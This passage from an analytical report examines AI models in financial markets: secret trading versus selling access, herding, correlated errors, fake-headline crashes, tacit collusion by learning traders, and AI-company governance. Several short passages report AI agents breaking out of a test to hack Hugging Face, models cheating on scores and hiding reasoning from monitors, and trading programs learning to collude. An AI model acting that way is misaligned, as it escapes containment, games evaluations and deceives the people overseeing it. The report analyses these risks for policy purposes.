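Suspicion alone can have a similar effect. In *When Silicon Valley Meets Wall Street*, Aoyagi and Sato (2025) modelled a trading firm whose technology is hidden from market makers. If the market makers believe the technology is very advanced, they move prices further after each order, which reduces the firm's profit. The firm's engineer then has to build something more advanced to make the job worth paying for, so the belief comes true. In the model, the market makers break even either way, but everyone else ends up worse off than if the technology had stayed simple.

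A general model's other uses count against Mollick's prediction. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year, or $5 billion over six months. If it kept its new model secret, it could still sell the old one, so it would lose only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. The trading profit in the earlier calculation was $625 million, or 12.5% of $5 billion. Secret trading would therefore earn more than selling the new model only if the new model would have raised sales by less than 12.5%, even before counting customers permanently lost to competitors.

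By the same calculation, a much better forecaster, with a correlation of 0.5 across 500 shares, would make more than $15 billion in six months. Such a forecaster is probably closer to what Mollick means by superhuman. But that sum would be a large fraction of the roughly $200 billion that Abramovitch estimates the whole trading industry earns in a year, and noise traders losing that much might trade less. So Mollick's argument looks weak for a model that is somewhat better than its competitors and fairly strong for one that is much better.

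Rivals would also catch up, and the first developer's profit would then depend on how they used their models. If a second developer reached the same level and also traded in secret, each would make $236,000 a day in the perfect-knowledge example. If the second developer instead sold its model to a hundred trading firms, the first developer's profit would fall below $1,000 a day.

A developer facing an equal rival also has a reason to sell. Cespa credits Fishman and Hagerty (1995) with showing that an informed trader can commit to trading aggressively against an equally informed competitor by selling information. Under the formula for N firms, if the first developer sells to three customers instead of trading, they earn $300,000 between them, and the rival that still trades alone earns $100,000. The rival's best reply is to sell to seven customers, and the first developer's best reply to that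 is to sell to 15. Neither has a reason to stop until almost everyone has the model and very little profit remains. This assumes that customers pay the developer everything they earn, and that each developer can see how many customers the other has. Competition between developers might therefore spread access more effectively than any one developer's good intentions.

Big Technology's argument for withholding top models is about products, and applies only when a developer's lead is narrow. A developer with a long lead should sell access at a high markup, while developers that are roughly level should compete on products.

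Trading suits a short lead better in that it can start earning at once, while software takes time to build and sell. But a trading edge disappears when competitors catch up, whereas software customers may stay. The article also acknowledged that withholding the models would probably destroy revenue from businesses that pay to use them directly, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

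Altman objected to withholding because, he said, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." This is evidence of OpenAI's public position in July 2026, but it does not bind the company, and Altman was not answering a question about trading. His statement would make secret trading more embarrassing if discovered, which matters more for a company about to have public shareholders. A developer unwilling to trade under its own name could still sell exclusive access to a trading firm, especially if it already had ties to one.

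### Who has gained so far

No one has tested these predictions on a frontier model that only one firm could use. The closest evidence comes from satellite images of car parks, which show how busy a retailer's shops are before the company reports its sales. Only some investors could buy the data. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when satellite coverage of major American retailers began.

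Investors with the data could profit by trading on it, especially when a retailer was about to report bad news. Short sellers, who bet on prices falling, became better informed. Individual investors' purchases became less well informed, and the shares became harder to trade around the time of the reports without moving the price. Painter told Benefits Canada that the data could be expensive, and that individual investors were on the other side of the short sellers' trades.

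This is close to what Kyle's model predicts when a few informed traders enter a market. The informed traders gain, others lose, and each order moves the price further. A general AI model could have the same effect on far more companies, since it could analyse any company's reports and would not be limited to companies with car parks to count.

Gains can also be unequal when anyone can buy the technology. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for risk. For a fund with $1 billion, that is $20 million to $40 million a year. Other kinds of investment company gained nothing. A May 2025 version of the paper also found no significant gain for smaller, younger or less active hedge funds. Sheng and colleagues traced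 the successful funds' gains to staff with AI skills and to ChatGPT's ability to analyse information about individual companies.

Sheng and colleagues could not observe funds using ChatGPT, so they checked whether its output helped to explain changes in what each fund owned, according to Goyal's (2025) conference discussion of the study. A fund whose analysts reached the same conclusions as ChatGPT without using it could therefore count as an adopter. A survey of fund managers supported the measure, but the funds that adopted early may also have been improving in other ways.

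If the finding is right, the smaller fund in the original example might pay the same subscription as its large rival and gain nothing. Sheng and colleagues also found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more accurate but at first widened the gap between informed and uninformed investors.

The gains may not last. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2025) found that hedge funds using AI did significantly better than others in the early years, after adjusting for risk, but that most of the advantage disappeared as AI-driven investing grew. The AI funds also beat other funds run by the same advisers, so better management does not fully explain their early success. The researchers counted a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*,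 a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Some of the later funds may have mentioned AI mainly to attract investors, which would make the advantage appear to shrink faster than it did.

*Trading with the Devil* (2025), a study of a single forecasting model, points the same way but is harder to interpret. It describes retraining the model, TimesFM, every week on the latest 12 months of market data. The best return the model could have earned for the risk taken fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The study suggests that the market was absorbing the model's signals. But the decline began before TimesFM was published, and publication caused no sudden drop, so traders using TimesFM cannot explain all of it. Other traders may have been finding the same patterns with different tools.

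The AI funds in Chen and colleagues' study also tended to rise and fall together more than other funds did. In Kyle's market, firms that trade alike make prices more accurate, but only if they are right.

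## Would markets be more stable if every firm had the same model?

In Kyle's market, giving the model to a hundred firms instead of one removes nearly all of the first firm's advantage and makes prices more accurate, but it does not necessarily make the market more stable. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes a stable system as one that absorbs an outside shock and an unstable system as one that amplifies it. A market can follow the news closely on ordinary days and still amplify a shock if most of its traders make the same mistake in reacting to it.

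*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports both results from one simulated market. Noise traders and AI agents trade a single share whose true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through and drops to $90 after two thirds. The agents see the price and a rough estimate of the true value, and in any one run they all use the same language model. The price stayed closer to the true value as the agents' share of the market increased.

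The researchers then told every agent, in eight pieces of commentary per round, that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times what noise traders produced on their own. Every order the agents placed had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but only 42% of the orders from agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so when it was false.

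The size of that effect is probably exaggerated. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so they were partly following instructions, and the simulation had no bargain hunters to buy when the price fell too far. But the result still shows why the benefit is hard to separate from the danger, since the same agreement that brought the price quickly to the right value when the agents had good information took it to the wrong value when they had bad information.

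### Crowded trades

Herding means many traders making the same trades at the same time. Suppose 50 hedge funds use the model, and its output has led each to buy $10 million of the example share from earlier, which has a volatility of 2% and trades $500 million a day. If one fund needs cash and sells, the square-root rule gives a fall of about 0.3%. If the model's output leads all 50 to sell on the same day, their orders equal a normal day's trading and the rule gives a fall of 2%. The real fall would probably be larger, because the funds that usually buy after a drop would be among the sellers.

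Quantitative hedge funds went through something like this in August 2007, without any help from language models. They cut similar positions at the same time and suffered extreme losses, an episode that Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, cite as a precedent. Their own paper models what happens to a signal (any pattern that predicts returns) as more investors use AI to find it:

half-life of a signal = ln 2 ÷ (natural decay rate + extra decay from AI trading)

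With a natural decay rate of 1.2% a month, a signal takes 58 months to lose half its value. If 70% of institutions use AI and the correlation between their signals is about 0.6, as Meng and Chen assume, it takes 18 months.

Faster decay is bad for the funds, and Hall explained how borrowing could make it dangerous for others too. As more money follows a strategy, its returns shrink, and funds borrow more to keep their own returns up. If a strategy's return halves from 4% to 2%, a fund that still wants to earn 10% has to hold five times its own money in the strategy instead of two and a half times (ignoring interest). A 20% loss on the position would then wipe out the fund, compared with 40% before. Hall compared this to LTCM, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. It almost completely collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

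There is less evidence that AI has already made real funds crowd together. Meng and Chen report that institutional portfolios became about 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but they generated these synthetic portfolios to match general features of American regulatory filings. The figure cannot show that real holdings converged, or that AI was the cause. Chen, Sialm and Xu provide better evidence because they used actual returns. They found that AI funds rose and fell together more than other funds did, though this does not show that the funds used the same models.

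Alejandro Lopez-Lira has looked for the same thing directly in language models. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), he built a simulated stock market in which language models with different strategies, information and starting wealth submit competing orders. The models followed the strategies he gave them, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. The simulation also showed how prompts can make the models behave in correlated ways that affect market stability. Risk.net quoted him describing "very strange, correlated trading behaviour" in work he presented to European regulators.

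If prompts are part of the cause, it matters who writes them. Fifty hedge funds would each write long, secret and different instructions, while millions of savers would mostly type some version of "what should I buy?" The same model might therefore produce more herding among small customers than large ones, although the large ones have more money to move.

### Shared mistakes

A market can set good prices even if most of its traders are bad at it, as long as their mistakes cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this argument assumes independent mistakes, and that traders running the same underlying model may share theirs. Ross and colleagues put it as a formula:

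variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of each trader's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors. The first term approaches zero as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. If each trader's estimate is typically off by $1 and the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by 10 cents. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is typically off by 71 cents, and adding a million more traders would barely reduce that error.

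Ross and colleagues put seven models through 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and value could explain. Their figures for what was left imply an average correlation of about 0.48 between different models, though some of what was left may be a sensible response to other information in the scenario rather than error. More capable pairs of models were more alike, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference.

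That last finding deserves some caution because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would. Several of the models were also small, and the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was well behind today's best. Other research is consistent with the finding, though. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

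AI models may share a tendency to misjudge crises. At an Atlanta Fed conference panel in May 2026, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, said he and his colleagues had tested models on seven thinly disguised financial crises and scares from the past century. The models tended to stay calm in the serious cases and overreact to the trivial ones. He attributed this to training on human writing, since people also predict badly at turning points. A single fund whose model made this mistake would lose money at the start of a crisis. If every fund's model made it, there might be few sellers for the first few days and then far too many.

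Even a mild habit can matter when traders share it. In a simulated market described by Vidler, a slight bias against trading in the language model behind the agents brought trading to a halt. One dealer with that bias in a market of ordinary dealers would have made little difference.

### One false headline

In August 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena showed the release to three current models, one each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all three sold their whole position. The models did the same when shown a made-up headline.

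Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that decide this way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the single fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. Two simpler controls prevented the crashes: an automatic halt that does not wait for the model's output, and hard loss limits outside the model. None of the seven published trading systems whose code they examined enforced a loss limit outside the model.

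The 400 simulated agents were large relative to their market, but real agents are not yet. Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. Even with that many, the joint order in the earlier Robinhood example would move the price by only about 0.8%. A small company would be much more exposed. If $5 million of its shares trade each day and the agents hold $5 million of them, one hoax could lead the agents to sell a full day's trading volume within minutes.

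Wide access also helps the attacker. If anyone can subscribe to a model, the attacker can test a hundred fake headlines on the same model that the victims use and publish the one that works best, whereas an outsider has to guess what would fool a model used by only one hedge fund. Hall asked whether a subtler attack could work, in which a tiny change in market prices flips a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". He was extending a 2014 finding that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it.

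### Learning not to compete

The dangers described so far come from traders doing the same thing by accident. Trading programs might also learn not to compete too hard, because they all earn more that way. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in an extended version of Kyle's market. In each period, two informed traders learn the value of a new asset and choose how much to buy or sell. The market also has investors who ignore short-term news and a market maker who learns from past data how to set prices.

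Both informed traders are Q-learning programs, which keep a score for every possible order in every situation they can distinguish. They raise or lower each score according to the profit that follows the order. They first try orders at random, then gradually settle on those with the best scores. The two receive as input only the current value and the previous period's value and price. They cannot communicate and have no instruction to cooperate.

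Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions, and continued each session until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. The programs traded less and earned more than competing firms would, though how they reached this result depended on the market.

When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news, the price revealed how the other program had behaved. If the price had moved only moderately on the last piece of news, both programs must have traded cautiously, and both did so again. If it had moved sharply, both traded aggressively for a while, which cost them both money. The threat of this loss makes restraint profitable, and cartels of human firms can work the same way.

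In noisier markets, the programs traded cautiously because they had learned to undervalue large orders. A large order sometimes coincides with a burst of noise trading in the same direction and loses a lot of money. The program then gives large orders a very low score and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would show the loss was bad luck. Since both programs do this, both earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

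If the ten fully informed firms in the earlier example acted as one, their combined profit would rise from $287,000 to $500,000 a day, the same as a sole owner's. Successful collusion could therefore cancel the benefit of wide access for the saver. But Dou and colleagues' theory also predicts that collusion achieves less as the number of informed traders grows, which is a reason to give a hundred customers access rather than three.

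Whether those customers share a model may also matter. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues noted that all their programs used the same algorithm, and that this helped the programs collude but was not necessary for collusion. They compared a shared foundation model to a supplier through which competing retailers coordinate their prices without dealing with each other.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers say there was none. He has a point about the word, and it could matter a great deal in court, but the traders on the other side lose the same amount whatever it is called. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the study had found one potential adverse effect, and that determining whether AI helps or hurts prices overall would need broader research.

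The result also may not fully apply to a general-purpose model. The programs needed at least 20 million trading periods before their behaviour stabilised. At one period per second, that is more than three years of trading days, though a firm could do the training in a simulation. In any case, language models don't learn to trade this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites research by Anand and colleagues which found that Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models, whose behaviour was varied and unpredictable. For the model in the original example, I would worry less about collusion than about the other three dangers.

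### Why the same model might not make the same trades

Some experiments suggest that AI traders would herd less than people do. In a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran classic laboratory studies of herding in investment decisions with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and were less influenced by market trends than people had been. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles, although explicit guidance could still induce the models to herd.

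This is good evidence that models don't blindly copy other traders, but weaker evidence that they would act differently from each other, because two copies of a model can make the same trade without any information about what the other did. The laboratory studies give each trader a different clue, whereas in a real market much of the information comes from news stories that reach everyone at once.

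Models do differ in other ways. In Alpha Arena, the number of trades varied ninefold between models given the same prompt, and in Wang's backtests even the same model produced different results when only the random seed changed. But random differences between copies of one model average out over many users, while a consistent leaning remains. If a million savers ask whether to sell a share, and 60% get the answer "sell" and 40% get "buy", there are still 200,000 more sellers than buyers.

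A firm's own data are a better source of variety. In the earlier example, funds with independent errors made much more money in total than funds with identical errors, so funds have a strong incentive to add something their competitors lack. Funds also have different clients, time horizons and limits on risk. People may also stay involved. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects that in the near term AI agents will mostly work as supervised assistants within limits that people set. A trader who sometimes ignores the model's advice adds some independence, at least until the model is right so often that ignoring it is hard to justify.

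### What officials and economists have said

In his 2024 speech, Hall stressed that he was describing future systems, not anything he saw in the market at the time. He accepted that AI traders might turn out as diverse as human ones, but his intuition was that they would not. He argued that once traders agree on the best kind of model, nobody has a financial reason to invest in a different kind. He wanted trading models to have built-in loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch.

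Two years later, the speakers on the Atlanta Fed's panel disagreed mainly about which problem to worry about. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, expected AI to make prices more informative by making information cheaper to produce. But he also worried that top trading firms would use it to infer other people's research from market prices, which would reduce the reward for doing that research. He thought AI might also increase the market power of the firms that move first, because it needs a large upfront investment.

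Kedrosky said on the panel that, in his simulation, AI traders needed to make up only about 6% of the market before it began to move in step with itself and go through a series of crises. He called the work "purely experimental" and gave few details, so I would not base a policy on the 6% figure.

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, presented his paper at the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole conference in August 2026. His main concern is that people may not understand AI traders, even though the AI traders understand people quite well. A human trader who sees a price collapse will usually buy only if the collapse looks like a mistake. If AI traders caused it for reasons nobody can understand, the human is more likely to stay out, and the market loses a buyer when it needs one to slow the fall.

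Brunnermeier suggests requiring a variety of trading architectures, and keeping separate venues for slow, simple orders so that human trading can continue if AI trading breaks down. He also suggests that no AI model should go on sale until the regulator has a more capable one. In the original example, the sale would have to wait until the regulator had a model better than the developer's best, which could use up the whole six-month lead. He thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks, and he deliberately wrote about an extreme case.

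In June 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, asked similar questions in a letter to Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Wang and Saxena, the 13 questions were about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokerages. It is unclear whether the SEC has replied. The focus on brokerages makes sense because the SEC regulates them directly, but a brokerage sees only its own customers. The model's developer is better placed to know how many traders are getting the same advice.

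### How many customers, and how many models?

The share of the market's trading that follows one model, and how much of that trading uses borrowed money, are better measures of the danger than the number of customers. Ten hedge funds with $10 billion each have a hundred times as much money as a million savers with $1,000 each, and they can borrow more. Selling to only a few firms would not make the market safe if they were the largest ones, since even a single fund can be big enough to need a rescue, as LTCM was.

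The number of models matters more, though its effect is limited. Suppose every firm uses the same model, which is typically wrong by $1 about a share's value, and all its users make the same error. If the firms instead split equally between two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.48, as in Ross and colleagues' tests, the typical error of their average estimate falls to 86 cents. With seven models it is 74 cents, and adding more could not bring it below 69 cents. At a correlation of 0.8, which better models might reach, a second model would reduce the error only to 95 cents.

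Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated trading. Their numbers support a slightly more hopeful reading, in which a second and third model help noticeably and later ones add little. But variety may not help at all against a fake headline. Wang and Saxena tested three models from three different companies, and all of them treated it as real. Checking a headline's source and setting loss limits outside the model would probably help more than adding a fourth model.

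If a developer with a six-month lead sells to everyone at once, many firms may switch to the new model because nothing else is as good, so the market's dependence on one model would be greatest during those six months. A staged release would leave most firms on older, more varied models until rivals caught up. That is an argument for going slowly, but the early customers would make money from everyone else in the meantime.

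The argument is also weaker than it looks, because the developer could get much of the same benefit without choosing which firms get access. It could sell to everyone while limiting how much money its agents may trade automatically, and raise the limit as competing models appear. But it could enforce that limit only on agents it runs itself, so the limit would not affect a hedge fund that takes the model's advice and places its own orders.

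## Who decides inside an AI company, and what do they stand to gain?

A developer could limit automatic trading or set other conditions on access only if someone inside the company noticed that the model traded well and thought it mattered. Developers designed their safety reviews mainly to catch models that could help people build weapons or hack computers. A model that traded extremely well but was otherwise harmless might pass every review, and whoever normally handles sales would then choose the customers.

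### How a model gets approved

After a review, OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities. It began monitoring all use of Astra in which the model had access to tools, such as software for running code. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that its largest planned training run was on hold. Astra was part of the reason, and so was a recent incident in which other OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company restarted its largest run ten days later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

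On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had set this threshold in its safety framework, a document in which a developer lists dangerous abilities in advance and commits to precautions if a model acquires them. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI planned to release it first to a limited group of users.

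OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how a model usually goes from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and then to outside customers. The model has to pass a safety review before each step. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

Astra's delay began with a test in an area OpenAI had chosen to track. If the staff had instead found a trading edge, they would have had no threshold to compare it with. They also might not have been the first to find it. The trading firm IMC ran the trading evaluations that Anthropic quoted when it launched Claude Fable 5, so a customer may learn how well a model trades before the developer's safety staff do.

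### What the safety frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have a threshold for trading skill or for harm to financial markets. The evidence is clearest for Google, whose *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Google says it keeps looking for other areas of risk, so it could add finance later.

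Google uses "harmful manipulation" to describe a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, not market manipulation in general. The term might cover a model that talked thousands of investors into buying a worthless share, but it would not cover one that quietly bought shares that later rose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. That framework lists hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August the company promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to reflect what future models can do, which leaves room for new areas.

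Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The log describes thresholds for weapons and for AI research, but none for trading. The log could leave something out, so it is weaker evidence than Google's full text. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between late February and late May 2026, so it could add a trading threshold quickly.

The managers could hold a model back without a threshold. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026, the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. A threshold would matter more if managers wanted to sell a model quickly and someone else thought they should wait.

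There are good reasons to leave trading out of these frameworks. They are meant to prevent severe harm, and a trading edge mostly moves money from some investors to others. The best argument for including trading is the risk of a crash when many traders rely on one model. But that risk depends on how much money is traded using the model and how much of it is borrowed, and a test of the model alone would measure neither.

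Some of Google's rules would also work badly for trading. Google treats small, private releases as potentially much less risky than large public ones, and may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Treating small releases this way makes sense for hacking, because fewer users probably means fewer attackers. But in Kyle's market, the noise traders lose about five times as much to one informed firm as to a hundred.

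Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. A model that stays inside needs protection against theft, but not the same checks on how people use it. If Google added trading to its list of misuse risks without changing this rule, a model it kept for its own trading would face fewer checks than one it sold.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic's updated usage policy requires customers to have a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk uses, including financial ones. If that covers professional trading, it might slow down a crowd of automated traders, but it would not affect which firms get the model.

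### How developers vet customers

A developer that wanted to restrict a trading model would probably start from its existing trusted-access programmes. OpenAI has one for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, and also vets customers for its biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

The release of GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 shows how such a programme can sort customers. Daybreak Red is OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work, such as breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI first gave the new model to select customers in that tier and planned to extend it to all approved customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Everyone in the tier got an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on the same day, but customers who had passed the vetting could still have to wait for the new one.

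For a trading firm, even a short wait could be expensive. In the earlier example of a model that forecasts 100 shares, a sole owner makes about $5 million a day, so a four-week head start would be worth about $100 million.

Anthropic said in 2024 that it would judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and on whether their intended use was beneficial. A large hedge fund with a clean record would easily count as trustworthy. It is harder to say whether its use would be beneficial, because more accurate prices help the wider economy, but the fund's profit comes from whoever takes the other side of its trades.

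Vetting can work for hacking because most of the harm comes from the wrong customers, whom a developer can try to keep out. But with a trading model, approved customers would cause the harm by doing exactly what they had said they would do. Checking every fund's identity, security and legal history would not reduce the saver's loss.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI's effects on society, has suggested a different way to choose who gets early access. On Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in June 2026, he said he hoped to measure how much Anthropic's models raise productivity and use the results "to guide some of our early-access programs". The quotation is from The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*.

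Clark was talking about speeding up science. In finance, the same measure could mislead badly, because a fund's extra profit would look like higher productivity even if all of it came from other investors' losses. Clark also suggested know-your-customer checks, like those banks carry out, that would let large firms such as drug developers use the most powerful biology models. Similar checks in finance would probably favour the large fund over its smaller rival, because the large fund has more lawyers and compliance staff.

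### Who could overrule the managers?

At Anthropic, the main checks on the managers are a trust and the shareholders' vote, and the managers largely control the vote.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They are also supposed to be experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the list doesn't include financial markets.

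Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the trust does not manage the company's daily operations. If the managers agreed to sell a model exclusively to one hedge fund, and the trustees learned of it, they could object and replace directors until the board stopped the sale. Since April 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has required the company to brief the trust regularly and has let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but the briefings and reviews might not cover the advantage a model could give a trader.

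Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single share of another class carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

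All seven founders work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and his sister Daniela is the president, so if they agree, they need only two of the other five for a majority. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to figures from Financial Express, which brings the group's share of the vote to about 61%.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule even the trust if the employees backed them. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders leave. According to Lichtenberg, the founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. In a dispute over a model with a six-month lead, founders with the employees' support would probably get their way.

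Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people might include savers who lose money on the other side of a customer's trades. But a duty to balance several interests gives the directors a lot of freedom, and they could reasonably argue that the revenue from that customer would pay for safety research.

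OpenAI's comparable check, the Safety and Security Committee, may oversee individual decisions, whereas Anthropic's trustees act mainly by choosing directors. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. OpenAI's arrangement might work faster if a dangerous model were about to go on sale. But its published description doesn't make clear which decisions must go to the committee, and a safety committee would have little reason to get involved with a harmless model that trades well.

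Google's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is. The outside assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the governance section thin and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement.

### What if the best models never leave the company?

Some employees want their companies to stop releasing frontier models. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Training that makes models more capable also makes them better at cheating to get a high score, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while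 others wanted to stop training new ones.

Under one proposal, the strongest models would stay inside the top AI companies, and outsiders would use products built on them for business, science and other fields. In finance, such a product might be a stream of forecasts or a fund that trades on them. Either would let the developer control how much money was invested using the model's forecasts, but the developer would also know better than anyone else how valuable the model was.

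Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for how it trains models and uses them itself. Anthropic was talking about safety, but the point also applies to trading. If a developer withholds a model because it might deceive people, and the model also happens to trade well, the developer has a trading edge that nobody else can buy, even though no one there decided that it should. According to Mills, both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

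Developers might also treat industries differently. In the Anthropic Institute's research agenda, Anthropic (2026) asked whether AI companies, together with government, might have a way to "control the rate of AI diffusion on a sector-by-sector basis", much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation, and whether doing so would clearly benefit the public. The question appears in a part of the agenda about jobs, and Anthropic has not said that it plans to do this.

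Applied to finance, the idea might mean that hospitals get a new model in January and hedge funds get it in July. That would be hard to enforce, since a fund could try to get access through another company it owns. It would also give a few AI companies a say over how quickly an industry changes. The Institute wrote its agenda with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board should at least know about the question.

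### What investors and founders would gain

Jane Street, one of the world's most profitable trading firms, owns part of Anthropic. It bought about 3.3 million shares for nearly $100 million in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its stake, according to *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* (桦林舞王, 2026), a Chinese article about Jane Street's AI investments. By mid-2026, after investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, those shares had gained more than fifty-fold, which would make them worth about $5 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the company.

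A small stake like this does little to align Jane Street's interests with Anthropic's. If exclusive access to the model in the earlier example earned Jane Street $625 million over six months, Anthropic would have to lose about $125 billion in value before the loss on Jane Street's 0.5% stake cancelled out that trading profit. So Jane Street would have good reason to want exclusive access even if the deal badly hurt Anthropic.

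Jane Street could not impose such a deal, though, because the founders control the shareholders' vote and the trust chooses most of the board. There is also no sign that it has asked for or received special access. Its stake is more likely to matter informally, for example if managers felt more comfortable testing a new model with an investor they already knew.

The founders have different incentives, because nearly all of their wealth is probably in Anthropic. After the public offering, each was due to hold about 3.2% of the class of shares sold to the public. If the company secretly made $625 million by trading, a founder's portion would be at most about $20 million. At the $965 billion valuation, a founder's shares would be worth up to about $31 billion, so a scandal that reduced the share price by 0.1% would cost the founder more than their portion of the trading profit. According to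 Lichtenberg, each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control.

The sum would be more noticeable to the company. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%. At that rate, $625 million would be less than 2% of six months' revenue but about a sixth of operating profit. The much better forecaster in the earlier example made more than $15 billion in six months, which would be about four times Anthropic's operating profit for the same length of time. An edge that large might tempt the founders, though a modest one probably would not.

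### Customers who are also rivals

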